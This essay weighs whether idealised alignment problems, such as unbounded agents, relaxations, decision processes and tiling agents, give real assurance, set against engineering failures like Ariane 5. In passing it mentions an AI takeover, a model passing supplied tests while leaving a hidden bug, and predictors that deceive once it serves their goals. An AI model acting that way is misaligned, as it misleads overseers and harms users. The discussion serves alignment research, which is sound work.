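# Whether simplified versions of the AI alignment problem are useful when safety depends on system details

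## The question, and what it means to simplify a problem

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Some researchers deliberately simplify the problem and prove theorems about the result. They analyse agents with unlimited computing power, decision problems with a handful of states, or a machine that serves a perfectly rational human. They reason that anyone who cannot solve the easy version has little hope of solving the hard one. Critics reply that safety depends on details such as a line of code, a batch of training data or a permission that someone forgot to revoke. Simplified problems leave those details out, so the critics think such theorems give little reason to believe that any actual machine is safe.

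The dispute continues. A survey of theory about large language models, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), treats the pursuit of mathematical safety guarantees as one of the two main lines of theoretical work on alignment. Researchers also keep proposing new idealised models. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) formally defines optimisation and catastrophe, and derives the conditions under which an agent with catastrophic values can get past an imperfect alignment technique. It is far from obvious how someone who must approve or reject a particular AI model should use such conditions.

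Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three meanings of "alignment". Some authors call a system aligned when it reliably does the task people give it, others when its use does not worsen undesirable trends in society, and others when a very capable system does not optimise for outcomes that people would not want, such as its own takeover. The definition above is closest to the task-based one, though it also covers takeover, since a system that seizes control is not doing what its designers intended. Jha and colleagues note that the earliest users of the term had highly advanced future systems in mind. Nobody had such a system to study, which probably explains some of the preference for simplified problems.

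### Relaxing, abstracting, idealising

"Simplifying" a problem includes at least three operations, though people on both sides speak of it as if it were one. Planning a road trip involves all three.

Suppose the destination is 400 kilometres away in a straight line. We can make the planning easier by dropping the requirement that the car stay on roads. This is a relaxation, an easier version of a problem made by removing or weakening constraints, so that every solution of the original also solves it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl used this example in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics* (1983) to show how a program looking for the shortest road route can use the air distance from each city to the goal to decide which city to try next. Every real route is still allowed in the relaxed problem, so the best relaxed route cannot be longer than the best real one. A car with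 a range of 350 kilometres will therefore need to refuel, whichever roads the driver picks. But a car with a range of 420 kilometres may also need to refuel, because the shortest route by road may be longer than that.

The same logic holds well beyond maps. In *Principles of AI Planning*, a lecture course, Helmert and Nebel (2010) prove a version of it for one common kind of relaxation, in which the planner ignores the harmful effects of every action. Any plan that works in the original task also works in the relaxed one, so if the relaxed task has no solution, neither does the original. But Pearl warns that a relaxed problem is not automatically easier to search. For example, if the tiles in a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three board can also jump diagonally, the solutions may get shorter, but the computer has more moves to examine at every step.

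Another way to simplify is abstraction, which here means leaving details out of a description without saying anything false. A road map leaves out the hills, the weather and the height of the bridges, but drivers can rely on what it does show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a planetary model that tracks positions over time and disregards every other property of the planets. (Researchers in automated planning use the word differently, for a smaller version of a problem.) Philosophers commonly describe abstraction as omitting what is irrelevant, but somebody has to decide what is relevant and can get it wrong. The driver of a tall van, for example, can follow an accurate map into a low bridge. Sánchez-Dorado, in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, finds the common description incomplete because abstraction also means ordering the relevant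 features and drawing connections between them that nobody had seen before.

Finally, the planner may assume a steady 100 kilometres an hour, with no traffic and no stops. This is an idealisation, a description that assumes something known to be false. If the route is 500 kilometres by road, the journey takes five hours under this assumption. Traffic could add an hour, and an empty motorway could take half an hour off. Unlike the air distance, which errs in a known direction, this estimate could be too high or too low, so the planner needs a separate argument that the false assumption does little harm.

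The same words can describe two of these operations, and the most important example for alignment is unlimited computing power. Asking which program would solve a problem if it could use unlimited computation is a relaxation. Any practical solution still counts as an answer, and a failure to find any answer is informative about the practical problem. Asking how an agent with unlimited computation would behave is an idealisation, and what is true of such an agent may not be true of any agent that anyone can build. "Unbounded analysis", the study of what a program would do with more computing power than could physically exist, covers both questions, which causes quite a lot of misunderstanding.

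### How scientists justify false assumptions

Physicists have used false assumptions since Galileo, and philosophers have asked what justifies this. The standard answer goes back to Ernan McMullin, who in 1985 used the term Galilean idealisation for adopting assumptions that scientists know or suspect to be untrue in order to make a calculation possible. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, retell his main example. In 1913 Niels Bohr modelled the hydrogen atom with a nucleus that never moves and an electron that obeys Newton's mechanics, although an electron in a low orbit travels fast enough for relativity to matter. The model still predicted a value for the Rydberg constant close to the one experimenters had already measured. A few years later Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model. His version reduced to Bohr's at low speeds and also accounted for fine detail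 in hydrogen's spectrum. For McMullin, scientists justify an idealisation in this way, by removing the false assumption and checking whether the result still holds.

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, question whether scientists can simply correct their distortions as a field advances. Scientists often start with the simple model rather than stripping down a full description, so they have no removed details to restore. Luo and Chua accept this objection to demanding a return to the complete truth, but argue that researchers can still replace some false assumptions with less false ones and learn the range within which the model holds. Comparing Sommerfeld's atom with Bohr's was worthwhile even though Sommerfeld's proton still had no inner structure. Luo and Chua's more modest standard seems the fair one for alignment theory, because no one has a complete account of a large neural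 network to return to.

The check can fail because a real system may not behave more like the ideal one as it approaches the ideal conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. At what physicists call a singular limit, the system at the limit behaves differently from the systems approaching it. The best-known examples come from the theory of phase transitions. So a theorem about infinite computing power leaves open whether larger and larger computers would approach the behaviour it describes.

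Scientists intend to correct some idealisations later, but not all of them. Michael Weisberg's paper *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into theories. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) summarises Weisberg's three kinds by their purpose. Galilean idealisation makes a problem tractable, and scientists should remove the distortions once they have better mathematics or faster computers. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. Boyle's law, for example, ignores collisions between gas molecules, and there is no reason to add them back because they do not change the prediction at low pressure. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several incompatible models because no single one serves every purpose, as the US National Weather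 Service does when it forecasts with three.

Rohwer and Rice argue that the list is missing an entry. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, a model of why animals of the same species often hold back in fights. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, and doves retreat when an opponent escalates. If the prize adds 2 units of reproductive success and an injury subtracts 4, a lone hawk among doves does better than they do, as does a lone dove among hawks, so the population settles at half of each. The game assumes an infinite population that pairs off at random and reproduces asexually, and it isn't meant to describe any real species. It shows that natural selection acting on individuals could produce restraint, which many biologists had thought required selection between groups.

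These distinctions help because each kind of idealisation requires different further work from the theorist. Someone who offers a Galilean theory of AI agents must later produce a version with realistic computing power. Someone who offers a minimalist theory must show that the omitted details make no difference, which the critics deny. Someone who offers a theory in the style of Hawk-Dove has much less to do, but the theory can only establish that something is possible.

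### Decision processes and language models

Much of the simplified work on alignment uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. In the road trip, the states could be four towns, A, B, C and the destination D, and the actions could be the roads out of each town. The reward for taking a road is minus the number of hours it takes, so a higher reward means a shorter trip. From A, the road to B takes three hours and the road to C takes two. The road from B to D takes two hours, and the road from C to D takes four. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, for instance "at A go to B, at B go to D, at C go to D". An agent that starts at A and follows this policy collects −5, while one that takes the quicker first road to C collects −6. An optimal policy collects the most reward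 possible, so here it goes through B. When chance affects the outcome, an optimal policy collects the most reward on average. Suppose the road from B needs a ferry that sails only half the time, and each missed sailing adds two hours. The driver misses one sailing on average, so the expected time from B to D rises from two hours to four, and the optimal policy now goes through C. "Markov" means that the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. Many versions also include a discount factor, a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

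A road map might well omit the small ferry that reversed the best decision. Whether details of a real AI system can do the same depends on where in the system they are, which requires a rough understanding of how developers make a language model. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. In pretraining, developers feed it enormous amounts of text, split into words and fragments called tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the values so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grade may come from an automatic check or from a second network that has learned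 to predict which answers people prefer. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* describes the method that uses a second network, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, as supplying "a partial encoding of human values".

One can describe this last stage as a Markov decision process, in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model and the reward is the grade. This description is correct, but it leaves out the script that computes the reward, which may contain a bug. It also leaves out the rule that splits text into tokens, the filter that removed some documents from the training data, the standing instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation, and the list of files and programs that the finished system may touch. These are low-level details, meaning specifics of code, hardware, training data or set-up that a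 high-level description omits. The grade is also only a stand-in for what people want. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the whole alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training. It gives the example of a model that, when asked to speed up some code, passes every test supplied but leaves a subtle bug that appears on an input nobody tested. This definition is high-level, but the size of the gap in a given case depends on which tests somebody wrote.

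### What can carry over to a real system

"Useful" can mean several things, but both camps tend to argue as if it meant one. According to Laymon (1989), experiments show how closely a theory and its idealisations fit a particular case, and an engineer then needs to know how well that fit will extend to new cases. Someone who wants assurance, meaning justified confidence that a particular system is safe, needs to know the same thing. Someone who wants to understand a type of problem can accept less. Four things can transfer from a simplified problem to a real system.

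The most valuable result a simplified problem can give is a guarantee. In 1736 Leonhard Euler reduced the city of Königsberg to four areas of land and seven bridges and proved that no walk crosses each bridge exactly once. The proof held for every walker in the real city because nothing he had left out could affect it. The next most valuable result is a design. Naval engineers test a hull on a 1:100 model and build the ship to the same shape, even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they cannot get the ship's water resistance by multiplying the model's by a hundred. A simplified problem may also yield only a warning. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the car market ignores almost everything except that sellers know more about their cars than buyers do. That is enough to show that such a gap can lower the price of sound used cars, but not enough for a dealer to estimate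 by how much. Sometimes a simplified problem provides only a vocabulary. People speak of a prisoner's dilemma in arms races and fisheries that meet few of the formal conditions of the game.

Only a guarantee gives direct assurance, and only if the real system satisfies the assumptions of the proof. A design still has to be built and tested. A warning helps testers decide where to look, and it deserves credit if the failure later appears in a real system, more so if nobody would otherwise have expected it. A vocabulary takes little effort to produce, but people can find it hard to look for a problem they have no word for. The six cases that follow range from an agent with infinite computing power to small changes in training data. Each is judged by which of the four, if any, reached a system that people built.

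## The argument for solving an easier version first

*MIRI's Approach* (2015) sets out at length the case for deliberately simplifying the alignment problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that then had three researchers, chose its research problems by asking which parts of alignment would stay unsolved even if the task were much easier, for instance if computing power were plentiful and the goal very simple. Of those, it kept the problems that mathematicians could start on immediately, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve along the way, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

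The argument starts from the limits of testing. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the better ones, to produce an oscillating circuit. One successful design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using the capacitors a human engineer would have relied on. Tests on a simulated board with every feature the researchers thought relevant would have missed this, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception. MIRI concludes that the builders of a machine cleverer than themselves need to understand how it searches for solutions, as well as test it.

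Critics of simplified problems could use the same example. The circuit relied on a detail that any simple model would have left out, and a theory of agents with unlimited computing power leaves out far more than a simulated circuit board does. The experiment therefore supports the claim that testing is not enough, but it is no evidence that idealised theory will catch what testing misses. Defenders turn to the history of chess for that evidence.

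### Poe, Shannon and the chess machine

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet with a mechanical figure that appeared to play chess. Poe argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, and thought one could demonstrate this mathematically. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic, as in Charles Babbage's calculating engine, because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the last, since the opponent is free to choose.

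In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends. The tree of possible games is finite because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The program then works backwards from the final positions. It gives each earlier position the value of the best position that can follow if it is the program's turn, or the worst for the program if it is the opponent's. Each possible move is a branch in the tree, so the program can handle the freedom of choice that Poe thought no machine could.

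No computer could run this program. Shannon estimated that a machine examining one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. He therefore considered programs that look only a few moves ahead and judge the resulting positions by rough measures such as the balance of pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match 47 years later, with the help of several new ideas. One of those ideas was alpha-beta pruning, in which the program abandons a line of play as soon as it finds one reply that makes that line worse than a move already examined.

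In this case a design carried over to real machines, but the guarantee of perfect play did not. The defenders argue that someone in Poe's position could not have written even a bad chess program, because he did not yet have the idea of a search tree. Unbounded analysis likewise starts by assuming an impossibly large computer and turns to the practical version afterwards.

Chess is a favourable example, though, because its rules are complete and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so Shannon never had to define the goal. MIRI adds other successes, including work by Turing and Church on computation and by Kolmogorov on probability, which are good examples of theory that later proved useful in machines. But a list of successes is weak evidence of how often such theories succeed, because nobody keeps a list of the elegant formal frameworks that never proved useful.

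### What an unsolved easy problem shows

MIRI separates problems that people could solve with unlimited computing power from problems that they could not solve even then. It argues that computer vision is in the first group. Given an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers, a program with unlimited computing power could try every possible hypothesis about how the box works and discard those that conflict with its observations. It could then give the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score well, without any understanding of how those hypotheses work internally.

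Another example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, whose task is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nothing gives the program a score, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. It also has to keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, when its model may no longer include "carbon atom" as a basic object. In 2015 nobody knew how to write such a program for a computer of any size.

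If a relaxed version of a problem has no solution, neither does the original. But the relaxed version can have many solutions even when the original has none, and any particular one may be useless for the original.

A small routing problem shows what solving an easier version can provide. Four cities stand at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and a salesman wants the shortest tour that visits all of them and returns to the start. Going round the edge gives a tour of length 4, and any tour that uses the diagonals is longer. An easier problem is to find the shortest set of direct roads that links all four cities, whether or not the roads form a tour. This takes at least three roads, each at least 1 long, and three sides of the square are enough, so the answer is 3. Every tour also links the cities, so no tour can be shorter than 3. But the three sides don't form a tour, so they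 don't solve the salesman's problem.

The salesman can turn the three roads into a tour. If he travels along each road and back again, he visits every city and returns to the start, covering a distance of 6. If he skips the cities he has already visited and goes straight home from the last one, the distance falls to 4. The same method works for any number of cities, provided that a direct road is never longer than a detour, and the resulting tour is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

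Alignment theory has nothing like that factor of two, because no comparable theorem connects a safe agent with unlimited computing power to a safe agent on a real computer. In optimisation, researchers can often say how far a relaxed answer may be from the real one, and sometimes how good any practical repair could be. One such limit follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for a whole range of problems, it is computationally intractable to do even slightly better than one standard kind of relaxation.

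The argument for unbounded analysis also uses a weaker form of this logic, because the relaxed alignment problem has not been proven unsolvable, only left unsolved so far. People already knew that the original problem was unsolved, but the relaxed version rules out one explanation. If a problem stays unsolved even with unlimited computing power, a lack of computing power is not the reason, and faster chips alone will not solve it. The problem might still turn out to be easy, since very few people had tried to solve it.

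Even this conclusion holds only if the easier problem is a true relaxation, meaning that any solution to the real problem would also solve it. The diamond problem may not be one, because it removes the limit on computing power but also asks for a machine that pursues a goal in the world entirely on its own. If developers found a safe way to train assistants on tasks that people can check, guided by people's approval, they might have aligned AI without any idea of how to build a diamond maximiser. Researchers who favour this kind of training have long doubted that the puzzles of idealised agents are part of the problem they care about. MIRI replies that a reward signal controlled by a much less intelligent supervisor will not always be enough to produce correct behaviour in a very intelligent machine. The relaxation argument cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what real alignment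 requires.

### Permission to use unlimited computing power

A theorist could remove many different constraints, so defenders of this approach have to explain why they remove limits on computing power. They argue that planning should start from whatever is scarce. The driver of an electric car may have to plan the whole route around chargers, whereas the driver of a petrol car can leave filling stations until last because they are everywhere. Computing power and data have both been growing quickly, and enough of them makes accurate prediction possible. They therefore think it makes sense to treat all three as plentiful and ask what would still go wrong.

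Another, more practical reason is that algorithms are usually simpler when they can use unlimited resources. For example, trying every possibility is easier to invent than the methods engineers use to train neural networks. Once theorists have found the inefficient method, they can look for approximations to it.

One worry is that some failures exist only with unlimited computing power. Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that would require such power, considers every program that fits the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some theorists fear that a few of these programs would contain reasoning beings who predict honestly until misleading serves their goals. No existing algorithm has shown this problem, and nobody expects to run Solomonoff induction, so it is hard to say how serious the concern is.

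The answer to this worry is that a relaxed problem permits unlimited computing power but does not require anyone to use it. If a designer can avoid the treacherous programs by using some other method, those programs were never a hard problem, with or without the limit on computing power. A problem is a good candidate for being hard when no known method solves it even in the relaxed version. This seems right, but it also means that a theorist who finds a flaw in one idealised algorithm has shown only that this algorithm is flawed.

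When a reader suggested that vast computing power might make alignment harder, MIRI gave a similar answer, that one can always leave the power unused. Another reader then made a stronger objection. Even if unlimited computing power cannot make a problem harder, assuming it may direct attention to the wrong part of the problem. The puzzle about carbon atoms arises for an agent with a single true model of the world, from which it derives everything else. A real machine would never have enough computing power to use such a model. It would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and its designers would have to keep the concept of carbon connected across them. Ordinary AI researchers would probably need to solve that problem anyway, and if so, it would not meet MIRI's own criterion of being a problem they were unlikely to solve along the way.

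The same exchange contains a prediction that we can now check. MIRI's author strongly expected that a programmer from the future, asked how an AI system builds its model of the world, would explain an algorithm and show how it led the system to discover general relativity. The alternative was that the programmer would not know, having just trained a big neural network for a long time. Developers of language models today would mostly have to give the second answer. People built very capable systems without first solving the problem in principle, which counts against the view that this must come first. It does not show that such systems are safe, and MIRI's original fear was that people would build powerful machines they did not understand.

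### The cannonball and the Moon

The best-known defence of this work is an analogy with space flight. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* compares the institute's questions to asking how to fire a cannonball into a stable orbit around a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere.

In Newtonian mechanics, a cannonball fired horizontally stays in a circular orbit if gravity bends its path exactly as fast as the ground curves away, which requires *v*² / *r* = *g*. With *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared and Earth's radius *r* at 6,371 kilometres, *v* is about 7.9 kilometres per second. No cannon can fire a ball that fast, and a real cannonball would not get far through the air at that speed.

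Defenders of the analogy argue that anyone who could steer a rocket to the Moon would find the cannonball question easy, so it is alarming if nobody can answer it. An engineer who points the rocket's nose at the Moon and relies on steering will miss, because better fins cannot correct a misunderstanding of the trajectory. Defenders accept that a proof that a rocket would arrive in a perfect vacuum does not show that it will arrive in practice, but engineers can add steering to a design that works in a vacuum. The theory is meant to raise the chance of success from almost nothing to something, rather than from 99 per cent to 100.

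That is a fair answer to people who accuse theorists of chasing mathematical certainty, but the analogy supports less than its defenders sometimes want. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* grants that Newtonian mechanics would be very useful for a first trip to the Moon, but points to a host of other problems, many at least as difficult, that engineers also had to solve. The simplification also helped because space is nearly empty. Ignoring air resistance is badly wrong at ground level but almost exactly right above a few hundred kilometres, where the rocket spends most of its journey, so engineers could use the simple theory there and treat the remaining air as a correction. Nobody has identified a comparable region for AI, where the omitted details matter little and a simple theory works well.

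### Losing the hard part

In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, Turner (2020) describes a newcomer who tries to meet every requirement for aligned AI at once and gives up in despair. He advises starting with the simplest version of a problem that is still confusing, and making assumptions freely as long as some of the difficulty remains. He says this tactic led to his theories of side effects and power-seeking. He warns that it does not work when the original problem is badly posed, as he thinks the problem of free will is.

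It can be hard to tell whether a simplified problem still has the difficulty of the original. The tiling agents problem is how an agent could build a successor that keeps the agent's goals, and whose own successors keep them in turn, like a pattern that repeats across a tiled floor. An agent with unlimited computing power could solve this easily by simulating each possible successor exactly, working out all the consequences of the successor's actions, and building one whose behaviour it likes.

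Theorists found this solution worthless because it relied on an agent simulating its successor exactly, which is possible only if the agent is larger than the successor. Each generation would have to be smaller than the last, but the theorists were interested in successors at least as capable as their makers. So they added the requirement that an agent be able to approve a successor on general grounds, without knowing precisely what it will do.

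With this requirement the problem is hard again, even on an unlimited computer. An agent that acts only when it can prove from its axioms that an action is safe may want to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove that any action those axioms prove safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The agent therefore cannot give the general proof it needs to approve the successor. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only a weaker one still.

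Here the relaxed problem exposed a real puzzle without needing a realistic AI. Whether the puzzle matters to real AI is less clear, and so far at most a warning has carried over. Its defenders accept that it may be a side effect of using formal logic and might not trouble an agent that reasons with probabilities, but they challenge doubters to show how probabilities would remove it. Researchers worked on the problem for about nine years purely on paper. Meanwhile, AI companies decide whether to trust a new model by training and testing it, and no model has to approve its successor by proof.

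A theorist can also keep the hard part in the problem but hide it in an undefined term. For example, an early computer scientist might define the ideal chess program as the one that always chooses the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". This definition looks rigorous, but it gives the scientist no way to write the routine that computes goodness.

Theorists can specify an agent with unlimited computing power if a perfect barrier separates it from the world, so that nothing it does can damage its own workings. Without the barrier, the agent might drop an anvil on its own head, and nobody knows how to write the program. Theorists could write the value of an action *a* as E[reward | *a*] + *R*(*a*), where the first term is the reward the agent expects and *R*(*a*) is the value of the action's effects on the agent itself, but this solves nothing unless somebody explains how to compute *R*.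 Defenders of solving an easier version first check for such gaps by asking whether they could write a complete program, with no undefined parts, for an impossibly large computer, a test that Shannon's chess program passes.

Experiments can also leave out the hard part of the problem. *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the core danger as optimisation that has no known limit and that nobody can interrupt. It warns that researchers who study a concrete case in machine learning may be studying one far simpler than the cases that matter, or a different problem. A test on today's models is also a simplified version of the problem, so whoever runs it should also explain why the result should carry over.

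### When proofs are cheap

The method's defenders used to look for these failures by being suspicious of any paper that had been too easy to write. That rule is much less useful now. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes AI systems as having become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude models. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of each at very roughly $100 to $1,000. In 2015 MIRI had more formal questions than its three researchers could work through, whereas a similar group today could give every question on its list to an AI system.

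Some alignment researchers already work this way. Resolution, an AI safety start-up, spent about a week and an estimated $135,000 translating a major theorem of geometry, the resolution of singularities, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A researcher chose the theorem and developed the plan with AI agents, and the agents then did most of the remaining work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that the company has since used the result to extend singular learning theory, which relates the geometry of a network's errors to how the network behaves on new inputs. Resolution hopes eventually to use this theory to shape what models learn.

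Choosing the right theorem has not become easier to the same degree as proving one. Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but Leech and colleagues point out that someone must also confirm that the statement matches the original problem. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have long agreed on how to state it. For a claim such as "this agent will not resist correction", finding the right formal statement is most of the work. Even if an AI system settled every open question about tiling agents in formal logic, researchers would still not know whether formal logic was the right setting.

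Mathematicians describe something similar in their field. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that a language model can produce a decent result within an hour, and expect their profession to shift towards judgment, vision and deep understanding. The theme of Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) is that people can still decide which mathematics is worth doing. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a personal productivity gain of only about 50 per cent, because proving things is just one of the steps. MIRI's history suggests that finding a good direction is a bottleneck in alignment too. Its leaders came to feel that their past research had failed, and they turned to other work when they could not find a new direction that seemed promising enough. Faster proofs might not have helped them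 find one.

People often discover which problem they should have posed by trying to solve the wrong one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that wants to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically by analysing what the model has learned. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer writes that progress on concrete technical problems made the centre's larger aims clearer, which led to further technical progress. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose leaders include cryptographers, also expects definitions and constructions to develop together. If they are right, producing proofs quickly should also help researchers choose problems. For example, a machine could have found the worthless solution to the tiling problem in an afternoon, and the theorists could have added their extra requirement the next day.

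The value of solving an easier version first depends on whether alignment has a solution. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that AI systems may be able to do safety research before they become too dangerous to trust with it. One reader of the essay suspects that no alignment method will hold against a superintelligence with a strong reason to defeat it, in which case an automated researcher would have no solution to find. Specialists also disagree. In an August 2026 debate published by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent machines was beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, indicated strong disagreement. The most decisive result a relaxed problem could produce would be a proof that no solution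 exists even with unlimited computing power, since that would also rule out every practical solution, though only under the definition of alignment used in the proof.

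## The argument that safety is decided by details

Most critics of simplified alignment problems accept the theorems and doubt that they have much to do with real machines. Their objection has four steps:

1. When a system fails dangerously, the cause is usually some specific feature of the system as people built it.
2. Simplified formulations leave such features out.
3. A solution to a simplified problem therefore gives no assurance about a real system.
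4. Safety researchers should therefore work on real systems instead.

Few critics defend every step of the argument. Separating the steps is useful because someone can agree that idealised theory gives no assurance of safety and still think that researchers should work on it.

### What destroyed Ariane 5

Software engineers often illustrate the danger of small details with the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course, started to break up and self-destructed. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the conversion of a single number.

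The number was in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's position and movement, and it depended on horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On this flight the value was too large, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data to the flight computer, which treated them as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened.

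Engineers had written this code for Ariane 4. They had found seven conversions that might overflow, protected four, and left three unprotected to save processing time, because they believed those values could never get large enough. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal velocity much faster, and nobody repeated the analysis. The routine calibrated the unit on the launch pad and had no purpose after lift-off. It kept running into the flight only because this had once allowed Ariane 4's operators to restart an interrupted countdown quickly.

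A diagram of the rocket's main parts could not have revealed the overflow, which supports the claim that failures come from specifics. But the board also found mistakes that had nothing to do with the size of a number. The requirements for the unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody tested the unit against it. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, so they thought a unit could safely shut down after an error and let an identical backup take over. A very simple model would have exposed the weakness in that plan, since two copies of a program that receive the same measurements will make the same mistake.

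Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, thinks accidents typically happen this way. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that when software contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its requirements specified, and the requirements were wrong or incomplete. Other accidents happen because parts that each work as intended interact badly. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the jolt of the legs unfolding produced a brief false touchdown signal, and the software responded by cutting the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Sensors of that kind were known to produce such signals, and the software met its written requirements, but the danger could be seen only by considering the legs, sensors and software together.

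Leveson's method of analysis is therefore top-down. The analyst lists the unacceptable losses, diagrams who or what controls each part of the system, and asks what would happen if each control action came too late, too early, wrongly or not at all. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* recommends this approach for AI because it doesn't require specifying everything the system should do. For example, an engineer can protect a device from lightning by treating "outside during a thunderstorm" as a state that the design must prevent.

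This is partly a disagreement about the word "cause", since the overflow, the missing requirement and the habit of planning only for hardware faults all helped to destroy Ariane 5. It is more useful to ask which description would have let somebody find the problem in time. A test of the real unit on the real trajectory would have revealed the overflow, and a review of the requirements might have too. The claim that failures come from specifics is true but incomplete, because a description that omits most of the specifics can still show the flaw.

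This only modestly supports alignment theory, though. Leveson's diagrams are abstractions of a particular rocket or chemical plant, whereas an agent with unlimited computing power is an idealisation. Her work is a good argument for thinking about whole systems, but it doesn't show that researchers can learn about a system by assuming false things about it.

### Discovery and assurance

The claim that simplified problems give no assurance of safety is mostly right. Even programs with machine-checked proofs have failed because of things the proofs left out. Nobody can yet state checkable assumptions about a large language model's goals, and releasing a model because of a theorem about ideal agents would be a serious mistake.

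But this doesn't mean that all the effort should go to real systems, because besides providing assurance, research has to discover what to build and what to test. Stealth aircraft came up as an example in a long argument about theory and experiment in the comments on Nguyen and Barnett (2026), *PSA*, a post about how few people work on aligning superintelligence. One participant estimates that an aircraft's shape can cut its radar reflection by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that radar-absorbing materials contribute a factor of about 10. In the 1970s Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, calculated the reflections from shapes made of flat panels, because curved surfaces were too hard for the computers of the time. This is why the F-117 has a faceted body. The participant thinks that Lockheed could have built the aircraft with very few experiments, at perhaps 10 to 100 times the cost,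 but could not have built it by trial and error without the theory. An opponent replies that materials were the main obstacle, and that engineers developed those by experiment.

The calculations could not guarantee that any particular aircraft would be hard to detect. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built the stealth aircraft, recalls in his memoir *Skunk Works* that a test aircraft once showed up brightly on radar because three screws were not quite tight. Lockheed could not have built a stealth aircraft without the theory of flat panels, but it had to fly the aircraft past a radar to discover the problem with the screws.

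A critic can fairly answer that Overholser was applying well-tested physics, whereas alignment theorists have no equivalent of the equations for radio waves. This critic concedes that idealised theory could in principle lead to useful discoveries, but doubts only that it will do so often enough to be worth the effort. Most critics within AI safety argue something like this.

### Critics within AI safety

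Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, made the most careful of these estimates in 2017. He assessed MIRI's attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, after he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for it. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing formal theories were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about an advanced AI system if they have no good account of what it is doing. But he could not find an example of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. He expected that if such descriptions were going to help with advanced AI, some would already help with the AI of 2017.

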